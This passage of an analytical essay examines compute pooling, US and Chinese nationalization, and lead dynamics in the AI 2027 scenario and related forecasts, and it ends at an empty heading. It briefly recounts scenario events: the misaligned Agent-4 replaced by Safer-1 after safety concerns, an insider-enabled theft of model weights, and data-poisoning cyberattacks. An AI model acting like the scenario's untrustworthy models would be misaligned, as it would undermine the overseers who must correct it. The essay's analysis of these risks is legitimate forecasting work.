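A threat can also work without a court case. Baker writes that in some cases "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage." In November 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that Pentagon leaders had discussed using the DPA to press Nvidia's board to bring back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned. According to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*, the idea was that the Pentagon could make Nvidia shift production to military projects, which would reduce its profits.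 Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* adds that a Pentagon official denied the conversations took place, and that Nvidia's board reportedly didn't see them as a threat.

If the report is accurate, officials in 2026 saw the DPA as a bargaining tool, much as it is in the story. But putting an executive back in his job does little harm to shareholders, who may even welcome it. Giving up most of a company's compute is a far larger demand, and companies would have more reason to refuse and see whether the government would carry out its threat.

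### Rented machines, foreign sites and customers

If Anthropic were one of the five companies, OpenBrain could take over its rental contracts but couldn't buy the machines from it, because Amazon and Google own most of them. Amazon would want full rent, and in the story its leaders might not get a seat on the committee. The president would therefore need the cooperation of the large cloud owners as well as the AI developers.

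The merger would include both the owner and the user of some machines. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, so a sum of the two companies' compute could easily count these chips twice. The deal is also a small private version of what the president does in the story, since one developer hands compute to another, but Anthropic will pay much more than a token amount, up to 15 billion dollars a year.

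Foreign sites are a smaller problem. Dean expects AI data centres to use 60 gigawatts worldwide at the end of 2027, with 50 gigawatts (83 per cent) in the US. American companies own 87 per cent of the compute, so if power is a fair guide to compute, at least 4 per cent of the world's compute is American-owned but abroad. A host government could object to an American defence project taking over data centres on its territory. OpenBrain could leave these sites out, since the story already excludes 20 percentage points.

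Customers matter more. The DPA protects companies from damages if they break a contract to obey a government order, so customers couldn't easily sue for lost service. But businesses that rely on the five companies' models would still need replacements, and if OpenBrain served them, it would have less compute left for research.

Dean has the leading company using 13 per cent of its compute to serve customers in late 2027. *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), a Townhall opinion piece, cites an estimate that frontier developers currently use just under 40 per cent of theirs to run models for users. At these rates, between 4 and 12 of the 30 points that change hands would keep serving customers. At the higher rate, the merger would add only 18 points of compute for research. OpenBrain could move the rest to research by cutting the customers off, but then the president would have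 to defend the loss of services that many people use every day.

### Soft nationalization in practice

Kokotajlo and colleagues call their merger a form of soft nationalization, in which a company stays formally private but officials gain a say in its main decisions. Washington has taken several steps in that direction. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Trump signed an order in 2026 creating a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models and giving the government early access. In the White House accord of September, companies agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. Government stakes in AI companies, which were discussed in June, would be another step.

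Townhall considers the accord better than years of rulemaking and wants a second one, in which each developer would promise to devote at least 75 per cent of its compute to users. This would apply the same soft pressure for the opposite purpose. A project that kept the promise could use at most a quarter of its compute to build better AI, however many chips it had.

Supporters of full nationalization don't want the merger in *AI 2027* either. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into public agencies that make AI as a public good. Product development would be managed like a national laboratory and separated from the running of the data centres. Token compensation would be much more realistic once investors had given up on the companies than in *AI 2027*, where the companies are thriving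 when they sell.

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize AI companies and give their owners only "$20 and bus fare". The price is similar to the one in the story, but he objects to the companies becoming part of the national security state, as OpenBrain does. Free-market critics such as Grabow and the R Street Institute also oppose this kind of government control, so the merger would have opponents on both the left and the right.

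The case for soft nationalization is strongest where companies give up little, such as letting in evaluators or offering early access to a model. The 2026 agreements show that companies will accept this much, at least voluntarily. There is much weaker evidence that they would hand over compute. Townhall reports that several developers have committed $2.4 billion worth of compute to the government's Genesis Mission. At Dean's 2026 price, that would buy 120,000 H100e, compared with the 27 million transferred in the story.

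## From compute shares to months of lead

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has two or three times as much compute as DeepCent in August 2027 and is two months ahead. In the slowdown ending, the merger gives OpenBrain five times as much compute as DeepCent, yet a month later the two companies have about equally capable AI. A larger compute ratio doesn't mean a larger lead, because compute affects how fast a lead grows, not its initial size. A theft, a safety slowdown and cyberattacks also change the gap in the story.

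### The ratio with and without pooling

For August 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues give OpenBrain 20 per cent of the world's AI-relevant compute and China 10 per cent. If DeepCent uses all of China's compute, OpenBrain has twice as much as DeepCent. In a footnote, they have DeepCent using only 75 per cent of China's compute, or 7.5 per cent of the world's, which gives OpenBrain about 2.7 times as much.

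Without pooling, DeepCent would have only its own chips. If China's largest company held a quarter of the national stock, or 2.5 per cent of the world's, the ratio would be 8. The quarter is a guess, but Dean expects four Chinese firms to own 8 per cent of the world's compute between them at the end of 2027, an average of 2 per cent each.

| Compute ratio | DeepCent uses all of China's compute (10%) | DeepCent uses 75% of it (7.5%) | China doesn't pool (2.5%) |
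|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain before the merger (20%) | 2 | 2.7 | 8 |
| OpenBrain after the merger (50%) | 5 | 6.7 | 20 |

Pooling its compute lets China divide the ratio by three or four. The American merger multiplies it by only 2.5, because OpenBrain already has a good part of US compute. If both countries pool, the ratio is between 5 and 6.7 instead of 8, so China ends up better off than if neither does.

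Counting chips gives much the same ratio as comparing shares. On Dean's path, 20 per cent of the world's stock in August 2027 is about 14 million H100e, which is 2.2 times DeepCent's 6.25 million.

### How compute limits research

Converting a company's share of compute into months of lead requires an estimate of how much faster it does research when it has more compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, divide AI research into choosing experiments and carrying them out. They guess that an AI that codes as well as the best human engineer, but far faster, would speed up the writing of code about 100 times. They estimate that research as a whole would be only about five times faster, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to decide what to try next.

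Most of that fivefold gain comes from using the same chips better. A company with unlimited coders can use all its chips on its most valuable project, since the next experiment is ready as soon as the last one finishes. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this makes research 1.5 to 3 times faster. Smaller experiments multiply the speed by another 1.2 to 2, as does catching bugs early and stopping runs that have clearly failed. More elaborate experiments multiply it by 1.1 to 1.5. The AI coders are copies of one another and share blind spots, which may reduce the speed by up to a fifth. These guesses multiply to 5.8, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5.

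Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast a multiplier of 25 for an AI that also chooses experiments as well as the best human researchers. They start by imagining that everyone in the company works 30 times faster with the same chips, which leaves each researcher a thirtieth as much compute per hour of their own work. They estimate that people with that little compute would make progress at 22 per cent of the normal rate, so this first step gives a multiplier of about 7 (30 × 0.22).

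Kokotajlo and Lifland then multiply by 3 because there are also 30 times as many researchers, and by 2.5 because each is as good as the company's best. After a deduction for the lack of diversity, the result is 26. Another estimate, based on what five current or former employees of leading AI companies said in 2024 about a similar situation, is 24. A third method, which multiplies a list of separate speed-ups, gives 417, but they set it aside because it "feels too high".

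The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates use the same factor of 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, and both rely on a few people imagining a company unlike any they have worked in.

The same survey answers can show what a compute deficit costs. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that researchers with a tenth of their present compute would work at 40 per cent of their present speed. If the relationship has the same shape at smaller differences, speed rises with compute to the power of 0.4:

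speed of follower ÷ speed of leader = (1 ÷ compute ratio)^0.4

A company with half its rival's compute would then do research at 76 per cent of the rival's speed, if the two were otherwise equal. Its speed would fall to 68 per cent of the rival's if the rival had 2.7 times as much compute, and to 44 per cent if the rival had 8 times as much.

The 40 per cent figure rests on little evidence. Six AI safety researchers gave a median of 60 per cent in an informal poll, and Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this because they thought work at the leading companies needs more compute. The same six said that ten times *more* compute would make them only 1.18 times faster, while 185 people in a Twitter poll gave a median somewhere between 1.2 and 2 times. Losing compute seems to hurt researchers more than gaining it helps them. If so, pooling should do more for a country short of chips than for one that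 already has plenty.

### From research speed to months

A lead in months is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. It changes according to a simple rule:

monthly change in lead = 1 − (follower's speed now ÷ leader's speed when it was at the same level)

If DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and now moves as fast as OpenBrain did two months ago, it stays two months behind. At three-quarters of that speed, it falls another quarter of a month behind every month.

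Two companies at the same level have equally good AI researchers, so the difference in speed should come mainly from compute. If speed scales with compute to the power of 0.4, a company with twice its rival's compute extends its lead by about 7 days a month, and one with 2.7 times the compute by about 10 days. The true figures are a day or two lower, because OpenBrain had somewhat less compute when it was at DeepCent's level.

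A lead that grows by 7 to 10 days a month fits the story surprisingly well. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, so OpenBrain and DeepCent then have roughly the same model. Over the next six months, the lead would grow to between one and a half and two months, and in August DeepCent is two months behind. In the race ending, another three months would add three or four weeks, and in November DeepCent is three months behind.

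Some of the agreement may be luck. DeepCent takes about a month to get Agent-2 running well, which should widen the gap, and a spy sends it OpenBrain's research secrets until August, which should narrow it. The people who forecast the multipliers also worked on the story, so the fit shows that the numbers are consistent with one another but doesn't show that real research depends this much on compute.

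| Date in the story | Lead | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 6 months | 1.5 (early 2026) | no figure | no figure |
| February 2027 | almost none after the theft | 3 | no figure | 2 |
| August 2027 | 2 months | 25 | 10 | 2 to 2.7 |
| November 2027, race ending | 3 months | about 250 | no figure | 2 to 2.7 |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | none | at least 20 | no figure | 5 to 6.7 |
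| February 2028, slowdown ending | OpenBrain slightly ahead | 200 | 150 | 5 to 6.7 |

In August 2027 OpenBrain's multiplier is 2.5 times DeepCent's multiplier of 10, and its compute is 2 to 2.7 times as large. The similarity between these ratios is mostly a coincidence. OpenBrain's own multiplier was 10 in June, so DeepCent's reflects a model two months older than OpenBrain's. DeepCent's multiplier would be 10 at a wide range of compute ratios.

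The multiplier also compares a company's speed with AI only to its own speed without AI. A company short of chips would be slower even without AI, so its compute deficit compounds the difference in multipliers. On this basis, OpenBrain is more than three times as fast as DeepCent in August (2.5 times 1.3 to 1.5).

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, DeepCent progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". That seems too fast given the scenario's own multipliers. The compute deficit is the main cause only indirectly. On any given day, DeepCent's older model slows it down more than its shortage of chips does, but the model is older because DeepCent has spent six months doing research with fewer chips.

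In February 2028, OpenBrain has at least five times as much compute, but its multiplier is only a third higher. This is because the two companies were level in December, so OpenBrain has had only two months to build a lead.

Even so, the lead is smaller than the rule predicts. Safer-2, OpenBrain's January 2028 model, roughly matches the October version of Agent-4, which had a multiplier of 70. Safer-3's multiplier reaches 200 in February. If the multiplier nearly triples in a month, a one-third difference in multipliers amounts to a lead of about eight days. For a compute ratio of 5 to 6.7, the rule predicts a lead of about a month by then.

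OpenBrain may be spending time and compute on safety during those two months. Its researchers train many flawed models, read their reasoning to find out what went wrong, and try again, while DeepCent picks a safety method that it hopes won't slow its progress. The merged company also needs time to put its new data centres to use, so it may not benefit fully from the extra compute until later.

### The theft, the slowdown and the cyberattacks

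The theft of Agent-2 takes less than two hours and changes the gap more than anything else in the story. With administrator access from someone inside OpenBrain, the attackers copy the model from 25 servers in pieces of about 100 gigabytes. They transfer each piece slowly enough to avoid an obvious spike in network traffic.

Without the theft, DeepCent would probably have stayed about six months behind. Dean expects the leading company's compute to grow by a factor of 3.4 each year, doubling about every seven months. With half of OpenBrain's compute, DeepCent would have had as much as OpenBrain had seven months earlier, so it could have stayed roughly that far behind but not caught up.

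In August 2027, a company six months behind would have been where OpenBrain was in February, with a multiplier of 3 instead of 10. Without the theft, OpenBrain's multiplier would have been eight times as high as DeepCent's. The theft therefore moves China ahead by about four months.

Pooling compute and model theft help each other. A stolen model gives DeepCent thousands of good researchers, but they need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments.

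In October, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, and its multiplier falls from 70 to 20, a level it had first passed around the end of July. This safety slowdown, which has nothing to do with compute, sets OpenBrain back two or three months. DeepCent had been two months behind, and by December the two are level.

Cyberattacks make the later figures harder to interpret. In December, American attacks and DeepCent's precautions against them slow the company's research by about 25 per cent. For example, DeepCent has to test its training data many times in case someone has planted errors in it. By February, the slowdown is 40 per cent. Chinese attacks also slow OpenBrain, but by less.

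Kokotajlo and colleagues don't make clear whether DeepCent's multiplier of 150 already includes the effect of the attacks. If it does, DeepCent's multiplier would be 250 without them, which is hard to believe because OpenBrain has five times the compute and a multiplier of only 200. More likely, the 150 doesn't include the attacks, and they would bring DeepCent down to the equivalent of 90.

Sabotage on that scale would widen OpenBrain's lead at least as much as the merger. At the compute ratio of August 2027, the lead would grow by about 18 days a month instead of 10 if DeepCent were slowed by 40 per cent, and by about 16 with the merger alone. With the attacks already under way, the merger would add only about 4 days a month.

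Pooling its compute makes China harder to sabotage in some ways and easier in others. One guarded site reaches a high level of security sooner than many scattered ones would, and by December neither side can do much against the other's computers. But by February the Americans are targeting what the single site depends on, such as deliveries of new chips, electricity and the few people who work there.

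### Changing one input at a time

The table starts from August 2027, with DeepCent using 75 per cent of China's compute, and changes one thing in each row. The last column uses an exponent of 0.4 and ignores the small correction for OpenBrain's earlier compute.

| Change | OpenBrain's share | DeepCent's share | Compute ratio | Growth of OpenBrain's lead (days per month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 7.5% | 2.7 | 10 |
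| DeepCent uses all of China's compute | 20% | 10% | 2 | 7 |
| China doesn't pool | 20% | 2.5% | 8 | 17 |
| China has only 5% of the world's compute | 20% | 3.75% | 5.3 | 15 |
| The leading US company has only 10% | 10% | 7.5% | 1.3 | 3 |
| The US companies merge | 50% | 7.5% | 6.7 | 16 |
| Cyberattacks slow DeepCent by 40% | 20% | 7.5% | 2.7 | 18 |

Pooling saves China about 7 days a month, or between one and two months over the six months from the theft to August. Without pooling, DeepCent would have been a little over three months behind in August instead of two. That matters when the leader's multiplier more than doubles in two months, but it is less than half of what China gains from the theft.

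China's total compute matters almost as much as pooling. If the country has only 5 per cent of the world's compute, as the recent measurements suggest, OpenBrain's lead grows by 15 days a month even with three-quarters of China's chips pooled. Pooling all of them would only reduce this to about 13 days.

The leading American company's share could matter most. If it had 10 per cent of the world's compute because an equally large rival had another 10, it would gain only 3 days a month on DeepCent. A merger would then raise the compute ratio fivefold instead of 2.5-fold, so the American government would have more to gain from a merger in a market with two leaders than it has in the story.

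In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gains 16 days a month with the merger, so it needs nearly four months to win back the two months it has lost. Without the merger, and leaving out the cyberattacks, it would need about six.

The table compares total compute, but a company can also change how it uses its chips. Dean has the leading company, OpenBrain, using 28 per cent of its compute for experiments and 18 per cent for serving customers in the third quarter of 2027. With 12 million H100e on average, OpenBrain has about 3.4 million for experiments. If DeepCent served no customers and moved the serving share to experiments, it would have 2.9 million, nearly as many as OpenBrain. A state project could do this more easily than a company that needs its customers to pay for its chips.

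A training run that needs a fixed number of operations takes twice as long for a company with half the chips. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, training Agent-4 takes 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP and occupies much of OpenBrain's cluster for about three weeks. At the same efficiency, the run would occupy DeepCent's chips for six to eight weeks. Having less compute therefore slows training runs much more than the power of 0.4 suggests.

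The three-week estimate is doubtful. Kokotajlo and colleagues calculate it as if OpenBrain had 100 million H100e, which is Dean's figure for the whole world at the end of 2027. Dean gives the leading company about 15 million. With that many, the run would take about eleven weeks even if OpenBrain used every chip at 40 per cent of rated speed, so Agent-4 could not be ready by September unless the run needed much less compute. Dean puts the run at only about 10²⁸ FLOP.

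### How much depends on compute being the limit

The estimated lead depends a good deal on the power in the formula. If research speed were proportional to compute (a power of 1), OpenBrain's lead would grow by 15 to 19 days a month at the compute ratios of August 2027, and DeepCent would have been three or four months behind by then. If the 60 per cent from the small poll were right, the power would be about 0.2, the lead would grow by 4 to 6 days a month, and DeepCent would have been about one month behind.

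There is a good argument that the power should rise during a takeoff. Today's researchers spend much of their time thinking and writing code, so extra chips help them only part of the time. Once AI does that work almost instantly, experiments limit progress and every additional chip helps. Kokotajlo and colleagues use this argument in the slowdown ending. They write that brilliant human researchers could once make up for a lack of compute, but by December 2027 AI does all the research on both sides.

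The main counterargument is about research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a commentary on the scenario, agrees that researchers are constantly limited in how many experiments they can run. But it points out that some people at the big companies are much better than others at picking fruitful experiments, and that AI might become better still. AI could also reduce the compute each experiment needs by making fewer mistakes and monitoring runs as they happen.

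Taste has a large effect by Kokotajlo and Lifland's own numbers. They asked eight people who work or have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, including a 3.25-fold gain from choosing better experiments. If research speed grows as compute to the power of 0.4, a company would need about 19 times as much compute to match that 3.25-fold gain, almost four times the advantage that the merger gives OpenBrain.

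So if DeepCent's AI had clearly better taste than OpenBrain's, pooling American compute wouldn't preserve the lead. Kokotajlo and Lifland also think that AI could become far better than the best humans at choosing experiments, perhaps by a factor of a thousand or more. They see no sign of returns falling off among the best people and no reason to think that humans are near the limit. This is a guess about abilities that no one has observed, and most of the scenario's acceleration in the second half of 2027 depends on it. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a footnote to the scenario that a multiplier much above 25 requires better taste than any human has, because compute holds back everything else.

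Compute and taste aren't fully separate, however. A company that runs more experiments gives its AI more results to learn from, so having more compute may later lead to better taste. If this effect is strong, the company with the most compute will usually have the best taste as well.

### The later model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaces the two models behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The old model of when AI would match the best programmers counted only labour as an input to better methods. The new one also counts the compute for experiments, and this change alone delays the predicted date by about a year.

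The model now also assumes that the leading company's compute and staff grow more slowly, which adds about another year. It also assumes that AI that only partly automates research speeds it up less than previously thought, which adds two years. With Lifland's settings, the median date for an AI that matches the best programmers moves from January 2027 to December 2031.

After that point, the new model also usually gives a slower takeoff. In the old model, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one, so progress kept accelerating without any new chips. In the median run of the new model, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the previous one if only research taste improves. Successive doublings get faster in 38 per cent of runs, and in 17 per cent they speed up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*.

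The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it has little evidence. Only some of its model's settings come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on the speed of takeoff than on dates. Lifland thinks takeoff could be somewhat faster than the model predicts, partly because a company with vast amounts of AI labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments. Such a shift would also weaken the case for pooling compute. None of the estimates comes from a test in which a laboratory worked with much less compute.

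If the median run is right, a two-month lead matters much less than it does in the story. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 to 25 between June and August 2027, doubling about every six weeks. If it doubled once a year, a company two months ahead would have a multiplier only 12 per cent higher than its rival's. Defence officials would have less reason to fear that a short lead could leave an opponent helpless, and a president would have less reason to rush to take compute away from rival companies.

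But a slow takeoff also gives a difference in compute more time to affect progress. If the leading company's compute keeps growing 3.4 times a year, a rival with one-eighth as much has what the leader had 20 months earlier. China could cut this gap to about 10 months by pooling its compute. An American merger would raise it back to 19. The real gaps would probably be shorter, since ideas spread between companies and a follower can copy what has already worked. Growth of 3.4 times a year can't last, because part of it comes from the leader taking a larger share of the world's chips each year.

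Kokotajlo also no longer expects any one American company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain has in *AI 2027*, though he still expects roughly the same sequence of events, perhaps a year or two later. His present view may therefore be closer to the row of the table in which the leading American company has 10 per cent of the world's compute than to the scenario. In that case DeepCent, with three-quarters of China's chips, would have three-quarters as much compute as the American leader, and China's pooling would make the race nearly even.

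## How other scenarios and exercises treat pooling

In *AI 2027*, China pools its compute first, and the United States follows sixteen months later in one of the two endings. Most other writers start with the United States. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence (AGI) its top recommendation (Berg and Ho 2025, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*). AGI usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. People compare very different plans to the Manhattan Project, and only some of these plans would move chips from one company to another.

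### A merger that Washington starts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known pooling scenario in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicts that a US government AGI project will be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He imagines a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the government, or something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, rather than government ownership.

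Cloud providers own many of the machines that AI developers rent, so bringing them in solves a problem that *AI 2027* leaves open. On the amount of compute, Aschenbrenner says only that the project should use "every GPU we can find". Taken literally, that means a pooled fraction close to 1, compared with 0.71 in *AI 2027*.

Aschenbrenner expects fear to trigger the merger. Washington might see an AI hack critical systems, or learn that China has begun a large AGI effort. He thinks the discovery of Chinese spies inside the American laboratories is fairly likely to be a major factor. In *AI 2027* that discovery comes in early 2027, and the White House responds with guards and cyberattacks but not a merger. Aschenbrenner also wants the merger to happen a couple of years before AI starts to improve itself rapidly. He argues that if the government waits until the end, the secrets will already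 have been stolen.

He cites historical cases as evidence that governments can move this fast. In late February 2020 few American officials took the coronavirus seriously, and within weeks Congress had approved spending of more than 10 per cent of GDP. Einstein's letter about the atomic bomb reached the president in 1939, but the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. These cases are good evidence for a late burst of public spending but weaker evidence for a merger, because in neither case did the government's main response depend on taking working equipment from some of the country's richest companies and giving it to a rival.

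Aschenbrenner would also pool compute across borders. He wants Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies in the project, on the model of the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly combined their countries' atomic work. In the more ambitious of the two futures that Europe 2031 forecasts, Europe triples its share of the world's compute to 15 per cent by 2031, and about 9 of the 10 added percentage points come from the United States' share. This shift could make allied participation more important, because a purely American merger would pool a smaller share of the world's compute, while an allied one would still include the share that moved to Europe.

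An allied project needn't be led by Washington. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, examines whether several governments should develop AGI together. Forethought doesn't plan to take most of that work further.

### How much a national project could gather

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, estimate how large a training run a national project would allow by the end of 2027. They assume that the government starts the project, consolidates private compute, and spends a share of GDP comparable to peak spending on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, but they don't predict that this will happen.

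Berg and Ho estimate the compute available to a national project in two ways. The first is based on Apollo's peak spending of 0.8 per cent of GDP, which would be about 244 billion dollars a year today. They assume three years of this spending, with 80 per cent going to hardware whose performance per dollar improves by 30 per cent a year. A 100-day run at 40 per cent of the chips' rated speed would then perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The second is based on Nvidia's sales to American customers. If those sales stay on trend, the United States will have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s at the end of 2027.

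Berg and Ho give the result of the second method as about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in one place and 2 × 10²⁹ in their summary. The lower figure fits their other assumptions better. At 40 per cent of rated speed, 27 million H100e would perform about 0.9 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, and they double this because the chips work twice as fast on less precise numbers. Either way, the run would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's training run.

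Berg and Ho's mid-2025 estimate already looks low. The merged OpenBrain of *AI 2027* has about 45 million H100e in November 2027, well above their figure for a whole national project. They count only Nvidia's chips, which explains part of the difference. But on Epoch AI's later data, OpenAI alone would reach 27 million by the end of 2027 if its growth continued. Private spending on AI, which was approaching a trillion dollars a year in 2026, is also several times the Apollo level. Public money would now add much less than Berg and Ho assumed, so a national project would have to get most of its advantage from consolidation.

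Berg and Ho estimate that putting all the compute under one organisation would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five. That would bring future training runs forward by about a year, because the compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fourfold a year. The merger in *AI 2027* multiplies OpenBrain's compute by only 2.5, equal to about nine months of growth at Dean's rate. The increase is smaller because OpenBrain starts with a larger share of American compute and the merger leaves out more than a quarter of it.

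Berg and Ho don't estimate the US lead over China, and a year of scaling is not the same as a year's lead. Suppose the US has 70 per cent of the world's compute and China's pooled project has 7.5 per cent, as in *AI 2027*. The largest company in Berg and Ho's analysis would have about twice the Chinese project's compute before consolidation and about nine times as much after it. If research speed rises with compute to the power of 0.4, the American lead would grow by about 18 days a month after consolidation, compared with 7 to 9 before it.

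Electricity might be a tighter limit than they suggest. They estimate that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, or 0.27 kilowatts each, which is half of Dean's world average for 2027. The figure is low partly because they count the chips' power at 40 per cent too, although chips in a training run draw a good deal of power even when they do less useful arithmetic than their rating. At Dean's rate the project would need about 15 gigawatts, more than the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants that they point to for 2027.

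Berg and Ho would use the Defense Production Act to prioritize the project's orders for power equipment and to requisition electricity from nearby plants. Prioritizing orders is a normal use of the act, but requisitioning electricity is doubtful because the act's requisition powers lapsed in 1953. A project could avoid much of the difficulty by spreading its chips over several sites, as OpenBrain does, and Berg and Ho treat a single site as the worst case.

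They are more cautious about timing, because making training runs a thousand times larger usually takes a series of trial runs, which consolidation would do little to shorten. They think this may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. They also warn that a national project might begin during a war over Taiwan, when Nvidia could no longer supply the chips.

### Pooling after a war over Taiwan

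Such a war is the turning point of *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, a story a reader wrote in reply to *AI 2027*. It keeps most of the original's technical assumptions but changes the politics. A trade war cuts American companies off from most Taiwanese chips, and China's stock of old and smuggled chips can't keep up with even OpenBrain's slow growth. In late 2026 China invades Taiwan. TSMC engineers destroy their factory before China can take it, and replacing it will take more than four years.

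China then pools its compute. The American president, under pressure from a public that has turned against AI, instead limits the percentage of chips that OpenBrain may use for itself, to leave some for other uses. By early 2027 China has a slight lead, partly because of DeepCent's new model and partly because it stole American work.

The edge provides little benefit. DeepCent had hoped that thousands of copies of its model would work like thousands of extra researchers. But the copies' ideas are too similar, so the company gets the equivalent of about ten very fast colleagues, who triple the speed of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for the same effect in their forecast, but they guess that it reduces the speed by at most a fifth. The outcomes of both stories depend heavily on this number, which neither story bases on a measurement.

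A halt in chip production would also change how pooling works. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government mostly avoids a fight with its companies by sending *new* chips to Tianwan. Without new chips, it would have to take machines that ByteDance and Alibaba were already using. This would be harder politically but would matter more, since neither side could buy more chips to make up the difference.

One commenter on the story considers a future in which AI agents stay unreliable and Beijing never makes AI a priority. He expects American companies to have 10 to 100 times as much training compute as Chinese ones, a wider gap than the factor of 8 that *AI 2027*'s shares imply without pooling. If he is right, pooling would change China's position more than it does in *AI 2027*, but from a lower starting point.

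### A lead without a merger

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, from the American research organisation RAND, covers a broader set of futures. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 experts and wrote eight scenarios, which they sort by who gains power and how centralized development is. They call development centralized when one actor leads, so a country with one dominant company could qualify even if its government had not pooled any compute.

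The scenario closest to a national project is "The New '90s". AI favours attackers, and the US government decides to control its development directly, in a close partnership with American companies. Rivals trail by more than a year, whereas in *AI 2027* the gap is two months in August 2027. Pavel and colleagues suggest the longer gap could come from export controls that keep China short of compute, security that prevents theft, or China's failure to find a method that needs fewer chips. None of these requires a merger, and the new American data centres serve small companies as well as large ones.

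The United States also comes out ahead in one of the decentralized scenarios, where several companies and allied countries develop AGI and jointly deny chips to their adversaries. The grid doesn't show which route is more likely, because Pavel and colleagues wrote a scenario for every combination and chose extreme outcomes over probable ones. They still call the degree of centralization perhaps the most crucial factor, but they base that judgement on the interviews and their own analysis.

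### What players recommend

In a tabletop exercise, the players, rather than the writers, decide what happens. RAND runs a series of these exercises called "Day After AGI", in which players advise the president during a crisis. Girven, a member of the RAND team, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play. Each session lasts two hours, so the average session has about 13 players.

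One of the nine comes close to the situation in *AI 2027*. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of "Two Moonshots". Players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has chosen to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says its AI has crossed the threshold and asks the government for direct support.

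At Dean's 2026 price, plus the 60 per cent that export controls may add in China, 200 billion dollars would buy about 6 million H100e. The threat that players faced was therefore roughly the size of China's pooled project in *AI 2027*, where DeepCent has close to that much compute in August 2027. China would struggle to find that many chips for sale.

Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation for the American companies. They also looked for ways to give the laboratories sensitive or even classified data. Predd and colleagues report no call for a merger among their main findings, though they summarise arguments and don't count votes. Players who thought whoever got there first would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response and were ready to bypass normal government procedure. Those more worried about safety preferred an understanding with China,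 even if it reduced the American lead somewhat.

The fictional White House in *AI 2027* responds similarly when it learns that China is pooling, by helping and protecting its leading company and leaving the others alone. Two Moonshots mildly supports that part of the story. However, its players had two hours, and an American company already claimed to have AGI, so they had little reason to merge companies. They never faced the situation that leads to the merger in *AI 2027*, in which the leading company has slowed down and is about to be overtaken.

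Other games provide less evidence about how often players nationalize. The AI Futures Project's own exercises helped shape *AI 2027*, so they can't test it independently. *Intelligence Rising*, an AI strategy game that dates from 2018, has a longer record. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 of its games, but relies on lessons from the three senior facilitators, which are better suited to identifying general patterns than rates.

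### Whether a single project is inevitable

Aschenbrenner predicts the merger more than he proposes it. He calls it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a start-up develop AI far beyond human ability. If he is right, the useful question is how to carry out the merger well and early.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) disputes this. It argues that the government will surely get involved, but can do so through defence contracts and partnerships with several companies. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can each train one, split the revenue and still profit. The 2026 market fits this argument, as OpenAI and Anthropic both kept growing and some forecasters expected them to have about equal capacity by the end of the year.

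AI research could still speed up so much that the leading company escapes all competition. Forethought takes this risk very seriously but thinks the government could prevent this. For example, the government could make the leader sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one.

One commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, defends him by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium was the difficult step that governments could watch and control. The commenter argues that the enormous cluster needed to train the best models is a similar bottleneck, which electricity, aviation and the internet lacked. The comparison seems sound, but it supports government control in general rather than pooling in particular. Export licences and reporting rules also work through the bottleneck, and they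 leave the companies separate.

### Whether merging lengthens the lead

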